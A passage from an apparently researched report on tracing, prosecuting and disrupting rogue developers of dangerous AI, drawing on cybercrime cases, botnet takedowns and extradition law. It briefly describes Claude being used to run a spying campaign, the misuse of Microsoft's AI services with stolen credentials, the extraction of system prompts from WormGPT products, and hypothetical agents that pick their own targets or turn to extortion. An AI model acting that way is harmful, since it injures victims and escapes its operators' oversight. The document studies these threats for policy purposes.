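People also mix their own work with the model's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how programmers review each other's code, notes that responsibility may now be spread across the AI, the person who prompted it, the person who submitted the result and those who maintain it. A model can also rewrite a human's code. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) examined how well two older OpenAI models could disguise a programmer's style, and found that it was difficult to keep the program working.

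It is unclear how often investigators could still recognise the human behind AI-written malware by its style. But style was already weak evidence in real cases, and most of the arrests and identifications described below depended on other records, so losing it may matter less than it first appears.

### Servers, payments and people

Criminals need servers and web addresses, and they often reuse them, so a shared server can link two attacks. Hosting companies and domain registrars keep customer details, login times and payment records, which can lead investigators to a person unless that person gave false details or broke into someone else's server.

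A company that helps hide a website's servers from the public may still have records of who owns the site. Many booters use Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic, partly to conceal where their servers are. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a booter operator who was arrested in 2018 after an investigation into his Cloudflare service, which was linked to his Google account. The two companies' records connected his anonymous website to an account he used under his own identity, without either company having to analyse any malware.

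Bitcoin payments also leave a record on a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists addresses instead of names. Analysts usually assume that addresses which pay jointly into one transaction have the same owner, and group them into clusters. Ransomware groups try to hide where ransom money goes, so Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, looked at where it came from. Many victims hire professional negotiators, who have less reason to hide their payments. By following a cluster that probably belonged to one negotiator and then tracing connected payments, the researchers found nearly $700 million in ransoms that had not been publicly reported.

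This shows how money moves, but not who owns a cluster. Investigators usually learn the owner's name when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced 19 addresses used by the ransomware group LockBit. Much of the money ended up at two addresses that had each handled more than 200,000 bitcoin and seem to belong to exchanges. Only the exchanges' records could separate LockBit's share from other customers' money.

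A payment can also lead investigators to a server. When the illegal market Hansa moved its server to Lithuania, investigators found it through a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs. Dutch police then secretly monitored Hansa while users arrived from AlphaBay, a rival market which authorities had just shut down. A decade earlier, the FBI had run the servers of DarkMarket, a criminal forum, from its offices in Pittsburgh. Such undercover work lets police see who logs in, what they say and how they pay. It can still leave police without a user's real identity, and Vu and colleagues note that it raises questions about entrapment.

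Investigators can sometimes use records that a hacker has stolen from criminals and leaked. In May 2025, a year after police publicly named LockBit's leader, someone published a database from the group's management system. It held 75 user accounts with readable passwords, 208 negotiation chats and details of cryptocurrency wallets. Castaño and colleagues concluded, based on similar usernames, that at least seven earlier members had probably stayed with the group after a police operation. But anyone can choose a similar username, and whoever leaks a database can alter it first, so investigators need to check such material against other records.

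The most convincing published evidence that Rid and Buchanan found usually came from attackers' mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, a drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help, and the older post gave an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on the service that hid his IP address before joining a chat that the FBI had compromised. Such mistakes can connect an online identity directly to a person, which code rarely does. It is unclear how often investigators can count on them, because the public record mostly covers people who were caught.

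### The Mirai botnet, from attack to guilty plea

Mirai was a botnet of infected cameras, routers and other household devices. On September 20, 2016, its operators used it to flood the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with traffic. Ten days later, someone using the name "Anna-senpai" published Mirai's source code on a hacker forum. The post gave investigators an alias, but it also let anyone download the code and build a similar botnet.

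Krebs compared Anna-senpai's posts and chats with older accounts. Anna-senpai claimed programming skills that closely matched those on the LinkedIn page of Paras Jha, a Rutgers University student who ran a company that protected game servers from attacks. Older usernames and information from a business rival also pointed to Jha. Krebs named him on January 18, 2017, 120 days after the attack on his own site. Krebs had a strong circumstantial case, but as a journalist he did not have to prove it in court.

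The FBI's office in Anchorage was also investigating. Garrett Graff reported in Wired in December 2017 that one trail led agents to a home computer in France, which Mirai's operators had taken over to hide their own location. The computer's owner was innocent, but looked like a plausible suspect because they liked Japanese animation, as Anna-senpai appeared to.

Jha and two associates, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in December 2017, nearly 15 months after the attack on Krebs. Someone else used a botnet based on the published code to carry out the best-known Mirai attack, which hit the internet company Dyn in October 2016 and made many popular websites unreachable. According to the US Justice Department, that person, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in December 2020, more than four years later. Finding Mirai's authors did not reveal who was running copies of it, and the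 same would be true of a dangerous model that anyone could download.

### What an AI company's records can add

A criminal who uses a closed AI model leaves a detailed record with the company that runs it, whereas a conventional malware author has no supplier that collects one. The record includes the account's login times, IP addresses and payment details, as well as requests that may describe the target and the plan in the user's own words.

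Anthropic used records of this kind in 2025 to investigate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It noticed the activity in mid-September and mapped it over the next ten days, closing accounts as it found them. In November, it reported that a group had used its model Claude to carry out most of the campaign, and it concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. But it did not publicly identify any individuals and published little technical evidence, so outsiders could hardly check the conclusion.

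In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and produce prohibited content. It sued the unknown users that December and obtained a court order to seize a website they relied on. After the seizure, members of the group speculated about one another's identities, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The investigation began with the company's own records, but the seizure and the resulting quarrel seem to have helped as much as anything specific to AI.

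Neither company could have started this way if the users had been running downloaded models. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, came closer to that situation, since its seller said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model. Krebs still identified the person behind it as a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal by following the online accounts connected with its sale. He did so less than four weeks after the security company SlashNext drew attention to it. The seller needed a reputation and a way for customers to get in touch, and both left evidence that Krebs could trace.

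### Which model did this one come from?

Investigators who can obtain a dangerous model, or send it questions, may be able to work out which model it came from. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks extracted parts of the hidden instructions from two newer products sold under the WormGPT name. From these, it concluded that one used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other used Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

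A statistical test can indicate whether one model was derived from another, even if neither reveals its instructions. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same prompts to two models and counted how often their answers agreed. If the two agreed much more often than unrelated models did, one had probably been derived from the other. In trials covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, while the biggest open-weight models now have around a trillion, so the test may not be as accurate on them.

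Even a perfect test would identify the parent model, not the person who altered it. If the parent was free to download, the result would hardly narrow the list of suspects. The test would help more if the parent had never been released, because a match would indicate that someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Investigators could then concentrate on people and accounts with access to them. The test could also link two dangerous models to the same altered version, much as shared code linked Duqu to Stuxnet.

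Working hours and slang may also become less useful clues to where a developer lives, because an agent can work through the night and write in almost any language. If investigators discovered a group training a powerful model from scratch (case A), they could probably identify the people behind it through its staff, suppliers and payments. If someone uses a downloaded model at home, wants no money and keeps quiet, investigators will depend mainly on network records and on the person making a mistake.

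## What law would apply, and would it reach a developer abroad?

Once investigators identify the developer, prosecutors need an offence that fits what the person did, and police need a country willing to make the arrest. Someone who has used an AI agent to attack a hospital is easy to charge, because breaking into computers is a crime almost everywhere, whatever tool the attacker uses. It is much harder to charge someone who has built a dangerous system but not yet used it, or who has published it for others to use.

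### Is building the system a crime?

In the United States, building a dangerous autonomous AI is usually not a crime in itself. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without permission. Damage means any impairment of data, a program or a system. The law also covers attempts, but prosecutors then have to prove that the person intended to cause damage and took a substantial step towards it. Someone who trains a model that is good at hacking and leaves it on a disk has probably not taken that step.

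Krebs wrote on KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that creating malware is a form of protected speech in the United States, but that selling and spreading it are treated differently. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to a model's parameters, which nobody writes by hand or can read.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that about 80 countries have joined, goes further. Article 6 requires members to punish people who produce, sell or distribute tools for computer crime. It covers a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence, which usually leaves out tools that also have lawful uses. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes this wording as a compromise. The drafters had considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would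 then have depended entirely on the maker's intent. Prosecutors must also prove that the accused directly intended the tool to be used for a crime. Members may opt out of most of the article, so the law still differs from country to country.

British law is broader in one respect. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending that it be used in a computer offence, or to supply one believing that it is *likely* to be used that way (*Computer misuse offences*, on the government's legislation site). An article includes any program or electronic data, so a file of model parameters would count. The maximum sentence is two years.

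Read literally, the word "likely" would cover a great many ordinary tools. If 10,000 people download a program and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them will is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the maker developed the tool solely for crime, whether many people use it lawfully, and whether the maker gave it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. A maker's suspicion that someone might misuse the tool is not enough for a conviction.

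These tests would give different results for different rogue developers. A general-purpose model trained from scratch (case A) can write letters and repair software as well as attack networks, so a court could hardly find that its developer designed it primarily for crime. Someone who alters an open-weight model to make it better at attacks (case B) is more exposed to prosecution, because both Article 6 and section 3A cover adapting a tool. It is less clear whether they cover merely removing a model's safeguards, since researchers do this too. When someone builds an agent around an existing model (case C), the surrounding software and instructions may have no purpose except crime, so that person may be the easiest of the three to convict, though also the hardest to find.

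### The Marcus Hutchins case

The prosecution of Marcus Hutchins came close to testing whether writing malware is a crime in the United States. Hutchins, a British programmer, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that was spreading around the world. Less than three months later, FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas. Prosecutors accused him of writing two earlier programs that stole banking details, UPAS Kit and Kronos, and selling them through a partner.

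Techdirt's *The Indictment Against Malware Researcher Marcus Hutchines Is Really Weird* (2017) sets out two weaknesses that the law professor Orin Kerr immediately saw in the case. First, prosecutors had to prove that the two men intended to damage computers, but people who sell malware may only want the money and not care what the buyer does. Second, any damage would come from the buyer's decision to use the program, so it was uncertain whether the law would treat the sellers as having caused it.

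Some of the charges relied on a law against wiretapping devices, and Hutchins argued that software is not a device. An earlier court had agreed, on the grounds that a program cannot intercept anything until someone installs it on a computer. The trial judge rejected this reasoning because a computer without software cannot intercept anything either. In early 2019 he let all the charges go forward but left a jury to decide whether prosecutors could prove intent and causation.

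No jury decided the case, because Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019 to two of the ten counts, one for conspiracy and one for advertising an interception device. In *Marcus Hutchins’ plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2019) quotes the defence lawyer Tor Ekeland, who warned that the plea left the government's theory untested and would encourage similar prosecutions. Ekeland added that large companies lawfully use software with functions like those of Kronos.

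The facts Hutchins admitted in the *Plea Agreement, USA v. Hutchins et al* (2019) make it hard to fully accept Dissent's view that there was no evidence he himself intended to harm computers. He had sent Kronos to a man in California who he knew was breaking into payment terminals and cash machines. In recorded chats, he complained of having earned only $8,000 from five sales, when he had hoped for about $100,000 a year. He refused to sell the program himself because it was "too risky". The FBI's informants had also bought UPAS Kit for $1,500 in 2012 and Kronos for $2,000 in 2015. This evidence would have been much weaker if Hutchins had kept the code to himself.

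The purchases also helped the United States prosecute a man who had worked in Britain. Inside Privacy's *Government's Response to Malware Defendant's Constitutional Challenge Falls Short* noted that the first indictment hardly connected him to the United States. A later indictment described sales to a buyer in Wisconsin, and the judge ruled that this was enough to try him there. According to the plea agreement, the buyers in Wisconsin were FBI informants.

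In July 2019, seven years after the informant's first purchase, the judge sentenced Hutchins to time served and a year of supervised release. The judge said that stopping WannaCry outweighed the earlier misconduct (Moreno, 2019, *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case*, Associated Press). The journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2019), said prosecutors had also failed to show convincing evidence of specific losses.

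### Proving intent before any harm

Prosecutors could prove what Hutchins knew because he had a partner, customers and a grievance about money. A developer who publishes a dangerous model for free may have none of these. The developer can also say they were testing defences or studying AI safety, which is true of many people who do similar work.

Some rogue developers will leave better evidence of intent than malware authors do, because they have to tell an AI agent what they want. A written instruction to break into a named hospital shows the goal. If the agent has begun looking for a way in, prosecutors could argue that its operator has taken the substantial step that an attempt requires. They can use the instructions only if police obtain them, from the company that runs the model or from a computer they seize. The instructions are also weaker evidence when they are vague and the agent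 chooses the crime itself. A person who told an agent to make money, and did not foresee that it would turn to extortion, might lack the intent that most serious computer offences require.

Under British law, an unauthorised act that recklessly impairs a computer carries up to ten years in prison. The most serious computer offence, which covers creating a significant risk of grave damage to human welfare or national security, carries up to life. Both offences require an unauthorised act involving a computer, and publishing a model may not be one, even if the developer knows how dangerous it is.

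Laws on terrorism and weapons can apply earlier. In the United States, it is a crime to give someone property or services knowing that they will use them to prepare a terrorist attack, even if the attack never happens. Prosecutors could use this law against someone who built an AI system for a terrorist group. It would be less useful against someone who released the same system publicly, because prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew of a planned attack or intended one.

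### What the new AI laws add

By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models. These laws mostly require companies to assess risks and report accidents.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of models that used more than 10^25 operations in training, or that regulators designate | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
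| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

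The EU law is the strongest of these. The European Commission can demand information and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. All three laws could expose a rogue developer indirectly, for instance when a company reports that its model has been stolen, or when an employee uses California's whistleblower protections.

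These laws would have little direct effect on a rogue developer. Most rogue developers would fall below the thresholds, and even a well-funded group in case A could build a powerful model below California's limit, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. EU guidelines from July 2025 generally apply the developer's duties to someone who alters an existing model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. A server with eight H100 chips would need more than 16 years to perform that many, so nearly everyone in case B falls outside the rules. The EU law also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which might exclude a hobbyist who posts one for free.

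The penalties are also fines, which a person hiding their identity is unlikely to pay. More importantly, countries extradite people for crimes, not for breaking company regulations, so violating these laws would give police no grounds for an arrest abroad.

Britain had not passed a comparable law by then. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore stronger protections for hospitals and utilities through a cybersecurity bill. These would cover the risk that an autonomous AI escapes human control. The announcement covered reporting and responding to incidents, and did not propose a new crime of building or releasing a dangerous AI.

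### How fast a government can act against a known company

The US federal government has no general licensing law for AI models, but it can use powers that Congress created for other purposes. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. An executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), which describes these events, nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

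The Hutchins case took years to reach a courtroom, whereas the government got the models withdrawn in three days. It didn't have to identify anyone or prove criminal intent. Anthropic obeyed, as it ran the models on machines it controlled and had a great deal to lose.

An order like this could still be useful against some rogue developers. Wilfully breaking US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and disobeying a specific order is easier to prove than planning an attack. But the authorities would first have to know whom to order. US export rules have also generally excluded software that anyone may freely obtain, so it is uncertain whether they would cover a developer who publishes a model's weights.

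### A private lawsuit

Companies can sometimes act before prosecutors do. In 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of its AI services. It based its claims partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows victims to sue and prosecutors to bring charges. American courts allow lawsuits against defendants whose names are still unknown.

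A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and can issue urgent orders without hearing the other side. Microsoft obtained the order to seize the group's website this way. When it later named four developers abroad, it said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police. It also said it had identified two people in Illinois and Florida, whose names it withheld to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

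Microsoft could move quickly because the group had used its services and relied on a website that an American court could reach. A court order would have much less effect on a developer in Iran or Vietnam who had no American assets and used no American company. If the group had run a downloaded model, Microsoft might also have had no right to sue. The victims of an attack could sue instead, but few have a team of investigators.

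### Getting evidence from another country

When police need records from a foreign company, their government traditionally asks the company's government for them under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Officials there, and often a judge, review the request before anyone hands over data. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A hosting company may delete its logs long before a request is fulfilled.

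The Budapest Convention reduces this risk by letting police ask another member country to preserve data while the formal request is processed. Members also keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. The convention is 25 years old, but its members issue guidance on applying it to newer problems. In *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and cross-border access to electronic evidence* (2024), Eurojust counts 13 such notes, including ones on botnets and on obtaining data across borders, and considers the treaty still highly relevant.

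Some countries now let investigators demand data directly from a company abroad. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country has been able to order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that allow similar direct orders. These arrangements work well when a rogue developer rents a server in Frankfurt, but they give police no access to a server in Moscow.

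### Extradition and its limits

A country seeking a suspect's extradition normally has to show that the conduct is a serious crime in both countries. Under the Budapest Convention, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in each. Britain's offence of making hacking tools, which carries up to two years, would meet that test if the other country had a similar law. A country that has opted out of most of the convention's Article 6 may have no such law, and the request could then fail before anyone considers the evidence.

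Many countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, refuse to extradite their own citizens, with few exceptions. France and Germany also refuse to send theirs to the United States, but they can still prosecute them at home. The Budapest Convention requires members that refuse extradition because of nationality to consider prosecuting the person themselves if the other country asks. Allies sometimes refuse extradition for other reasons. In 2018 an English court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of hacking government computers, partly because of the risk to his health.

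A safe haven is a country that will neither prosecute nor extradite. Russia's criminal code punishes the creation of malicious programs more directly than American law does, but whether Russia enforces it against someone who attacks only foreigners is a political choice. Neither Russia nor China has joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, might eventually connect these countries with the West. It has its own article on criminal tools, and a member that won't extradite a citizen must, on request, submit the case to its own prosecutors. Countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not sign there. A year later, a Russian official said 95 countries had signed, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.

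The treaty's main duties begin only after 40 countries have ratified it, and signing alone does not bind a country to them. In September 2026 Vietnam's deputy foreign minister was still urging governments to hurry, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026). Russia plans to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026 with reservations of unknown extent, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*.

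The treaty's members will also need a working forum. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the convention as untested. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for their future meetings, mainly because they disagreed about how far civil society groups should take part. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that another UN meeting in January 2027, on whether to negotiate an additional protocol, could help Russia promote state control of information. Democracies will hesitate to share evidence under a treaty that might also help other governments pursue their critics. Even if the treaty worked perfectly, Russian prosecutors would still decide whether to charge a Russian citizen in Russia.

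### How often American charges lead to an arrest

The United States often charges foreign hackers whom it cannot yet arrest. In July 2019 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reported 39 such indictments against 120 people since 2014, based mainly on research by Erin Whittaker.

| | Criminal cases | State-backed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments | 25 | 14 |
| People charged | 54 | 66 |
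| Arrests, extraditions and convictions | 13 | 2 |

There was roughly one enforcement action for every two indictments of criminal attackers, and one for every seven indictments of state-backed attackers. This difference is to be expected, since a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to hand over the people who carried it out. Many indictments name several people, and one person's arrest, extradition and conviction could count as three actions, so the figures do not mean that half of the criminals ended up in court.

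The count also leaves out people whom police arrested before the charges became public, which may make enforcement look worse than it is, and offenders whom nobody ever identified, which may make it look better. It is now more than seven years old, so it misses newer cases such as the one over the malware DanaBot, a single US case that brought charges against 16 people in May 2025. Some of the suspects in the 2019 count may also have been arrested since, because such arrests can take a very long time.

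The Jabber Zeus case shows how long it can take to bring a developer abroad into custody. Jabber Zeus was a group that used malware to steal tens of millions of dollars from American businesses. In 2012 prosecutors in Nebraska indicted one of its alleged developers, whom they could identify only as "MrICQ". In November 2025 KrebsOnSecurity, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that he was Yuriy Rybtsov, a 41-year-old Ukrainian from the Russian-controlled city of Donetsk. By then, 13 years after the indictment, Italian authorities had arrested him and he was in American custody.

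Other people linked to the group fared differently depending on where they went. Swiss police arrested Vyacheslav Penchukov, one of its leaders, in Geneva in 2022, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. Maksim Yakubets, whom US prosecutors accuse of working with the group, remained in Russia and was still free in 2025. An old indictment can therefore still lead to an arrest when the person travels. In March 2025, for example, Indian authorities arrested Aleksej Besciokov, an alleged founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, while he was on a family holiday.

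Police can wait until a thief's next holiday to make an arrest, especially if the thief has stopped stealing. Waiting is a much worse strategy against someone about to release a dangerous AI. An arrest 13 years later might still punish the developer, but it would come far too late to stop the model from spreading to other people's computers.

### Whom Russia protects

Russia has become less predictable as a safe haven. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, argues that Russian authorities have moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. They arrest those who embarrass the state or bring it little benefit, and shield those who are useful.

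Two sets of cases support this argument. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Cryptex, an exchange that laundered money for criminals, and charged the man behind it. Russian police also acted against Cryptex and a connected payment service, with raids, mass detentions and asset seizures. Senior members of Trickbot and Conti, two linked groups behind many ransomware attacks, fared much better. Germany put four alleged Trickbot members on Europe's most-wanted list in May 2025, but by that autumn Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them. In leaked chats, several senior members discussed their ties to Russian intelligence, and one said his contacts there wanted information about Covid-19.

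The evidence for official protection is suggestive but far from complete. Criminals may exaggerate their connections in chats, and Russia may make arrests it does not announce. Recorded Future treats such events as indicators, not proof. It also reports that some Conti members were detained and quickly released, which could mean they had protectors or that the police had a weak case.

Even a developer convicted abroad may not serve the full sentence. In August 2024 the United States sent two imprisoned Russian hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, home in a prisoner exchange. Seleznev had been serving a 27-year sentence. A government that values an AI developer's skills could bargain for the developer's return in the same way.

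### Sanctions and rewards

When the United States cannot arrest a suspect, it can freeze any assets they have within its reach and forbid Americans from doing business with them. This can hurt a ransomware group, since a victim who pays a sanctioned person may be breaking the law. After the Treasury sanctioned Yakubets and his group Evil Corp in 2019, the group kept changing the names of its ransomware so that victims would still pay. The sanctions cost the group money and made its work harder, but did not put it out of business. Garantex also kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in 2022.

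Sanctions would have the most effect on a rogue developer in case A, who needs chips, cloud services and specialists, many of them from American companies. The November 2026 rule on renting out chips also works by putting pressure on suppliers. A person who runs a downloaded model at home and isn't trying to make money has little to lose from either measure.

The government also offers rewards for information, including up to $5 million for Yakubets and up to $10 million for Dmitry Khoroshev, whom it accuses of leading the ransomware group LockBit. Both men's names were already public, and neither offer had led to an arrest by late 2025. Large rewards may help more when police don't yet have a name, or when an associate can tell them when a suspect will travel, though a developer who works alone has no such associate.

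Governments might treat a dangerous autonomous AI differently from ransomware. Many ransomware groups avoid Russian victims, so Russia loses little by leaving them alone. An AI that spreads and chooses its own targets might hit Russian victims too, as Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine did when it reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. If a government believed that a developer's system could harm its own hospitals or banks, it would have a reason to act that Russia never had with the ransomware group Conti. It might also recruit the developer and keep the system for itself.

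## How do police take a botnet apart?

When police cannot reach a developer, they can still try to disable the system. A botnet is useful to its operator only while orders can reach the infected computers, so most takedowns try to break that connection. Police usually combine several methods because no single one removes the operator, the servers and the malware at once.

### Seizing servers and domain names

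In the simplest kind of takedown, police seize the command servers. Investigators study the malware to see which addresses it contacts, then ask police in the countries hosting those servers to confiscate or disconnect them. They try to do this everywhere at once, because an operator who loses one server can quickly rent another. During one week in June 2026, authorities from eight countries disabled 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to several malware services, according to Eurojust.

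Seized servers can also contain evidence. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how police found the customers of a botnet operator called "Superstar" in a seized database. But seizing a server leaves the malware on victims' computers, and an operator with a spare server can often reach it again.

Much malware contacts its operators' server through a domain name instead of a fixed IP address. The registry that manages an ending such as .com can redirect that name to a machine run by defenders, called a sinkhole. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole for commands and receive none. The sinkhole records their IP addresses, so internet providers can warn the owners.

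Some malware calculates new domain names every day, and the operator needs to register only one of them to regain contact. Conficker, which began spreading in late 2008, worked this way. As Hamminger (2019), in *The Botnet That Would Not Die*, explains, early versions generated 250 names a day and later ones 50,000, of which each infected computer tried about 1%. If defenders missed one name every day, the chance that a particular computer had tried a missed name after d days would be:

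1 − 0.99^d

That is only 1% on the first day, but it reaches 50% after 69 days. A coalition of companies, researchers and registries therefore had to work out the names in advance and block nearly all of them.

### Conficker after its authors left

The coalition sinkholed Conficker, and its creators eventually abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million computers still had the malware, according to sinkhole records analysed in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Because no operator was infecting new machines or fighting back, the researchers could measure how quickly people clean up an old infection.

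Owners removed the malware very slowly. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect. Differences between countries had more to do with their general level of technology and how many people used unlicensed software.

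Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw little reason to contact customers about a botnet that no longer did anything. But the neglected computers were still at risk, and some also had GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details. A sinkhole can make a botnet harmless for years, but somebody has to keep the sinkhole running, and the weaknesses that let the malware in may remain.

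### Disrupting a peer-to-peer botnet

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of others, called peers, and contacts them for updates. There is no central server to seize, so defenders join the network and change those lists.

*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) tested how well this worked on all four families of peer-to-peer botnet then active. It divided the job into three steps. Defenders first get their sinkholes onto as many peer lists as possible. They then remove the real peers from those lists, so that the infected computers can no longer pass orders to one another. Finally, they block any backup channel the operator could use to reconnect them.

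| Botnet | What made disruption harder | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Sality | Computers trusted peers that had answered reliably in the past, and newcomers could not easily replace them | They found one weakness but judged the design extremely resilient |
| GameOver Zeus | It blocked addresses that sent too many requests and had a backup channel | They could redirect computers, but only temporarily while the backup worked |
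| ZeroAccess | Peers constantly replaced one another on the lists | They could overwrite whole lists and expected a long campaign to succeed |
| Kelihos | The operators often changed its encryption and protocol | It was fairly easy to disrupt, and defenders had already sinkholed two earlier versions |

Every botnet in the study was vulnerable to at least one kind of disruption. But the tests on live networks were prototypes, and a full takedown would have to reach every part of a network and keep it cut off. Even an easy takedown may not last. Defenders sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third, with much the same design, was still running when the study appeared.

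Even counting the infected computers was difficult. Rossow and colleagues asked one computer after another for its peers, but between 60% and 87% of the addresses they found belonged to machines behind a firewall or home router, which outsiders could not contact. They therefore also placed their own machines in the networks and waited for infected computers to contact them. In the larger of Sality's two networks, they found 22,351 addresses in a day by asking for peers and 912,090 by waiting, so a defender who only asked for peers would have missed nearly the whole botnet.

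Ordering the infected computers to delete the malware would be simpler, and it might have worked on Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet that accepted orders from anyone who knew its protocol. But by 2012 all four active families required orders to carry a digital signature, a code that only the operator could produce. Defenders could therefore block the operator's orders but not issue their own.

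They could also have broken a network into isolated pieces without adding a sinkhole. This gives the operator no obvious machine to attack in return, but defenders lose contact with the infected computers. Rossow and colleagues considered it a last resort because defenders would have no record of whom to warn and could hardly correct a mistake.

### GameOver Zeus: a network lost, an operator free

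GameOver Zeus appeared in 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* puts the losses at more than $100 million. The botnet also spread Cryptolocker, an early form of ransomware.

The takedown began on May 30, 2014, after months of technical and legal preparation described in CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014). CrowdStrike and fellow security company Dell SecureWorks helped the FBI redirect the infected computers to court-approved servers. Each company employed one of the researchers behind the 2013 study. That study had warned that computers cut off for seven days would start trying other ways to reconnect, eventually including some of the 1,000 domain names that the malware generated each week. A lasting disruption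 therefore also required cooperation from domain registries.

Over the weekend, the operators tried to keep control of the botnet while investigators in the United States and The Hague worked around the clock. By Monday the authorities had freed more than 300,000 computers, according to the Justice Department (2014). About six weeks later, all or nearly all the active computers were contacting only the court-approved server, and the number of infections had fallen by 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The clean-up was faster than Conficker's, but more than two-thirds of the infections remained.

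Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with 14 counts as an alleged administrator of the botnet. In 2015 the government offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and believed he was at large in Russia (the Justice Department's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive*). Authorities had taken down the botnet without arresting him. But Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks, who co-wrote the 2013 study, said in eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the operators from building another botnet from scratch. According to SecurityWeek, some security experts later said the malware had reappeared soon after the operation.

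### Sality: 23 years old and still running

Sality first appeared in 2003 and became a peer-to-peer botnet in 2008. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike, the FBI and European police disrupted it. Tillmann Werner, who had also worked on the 2013 study, called it CrowdStrike's most complex botnet takeover.

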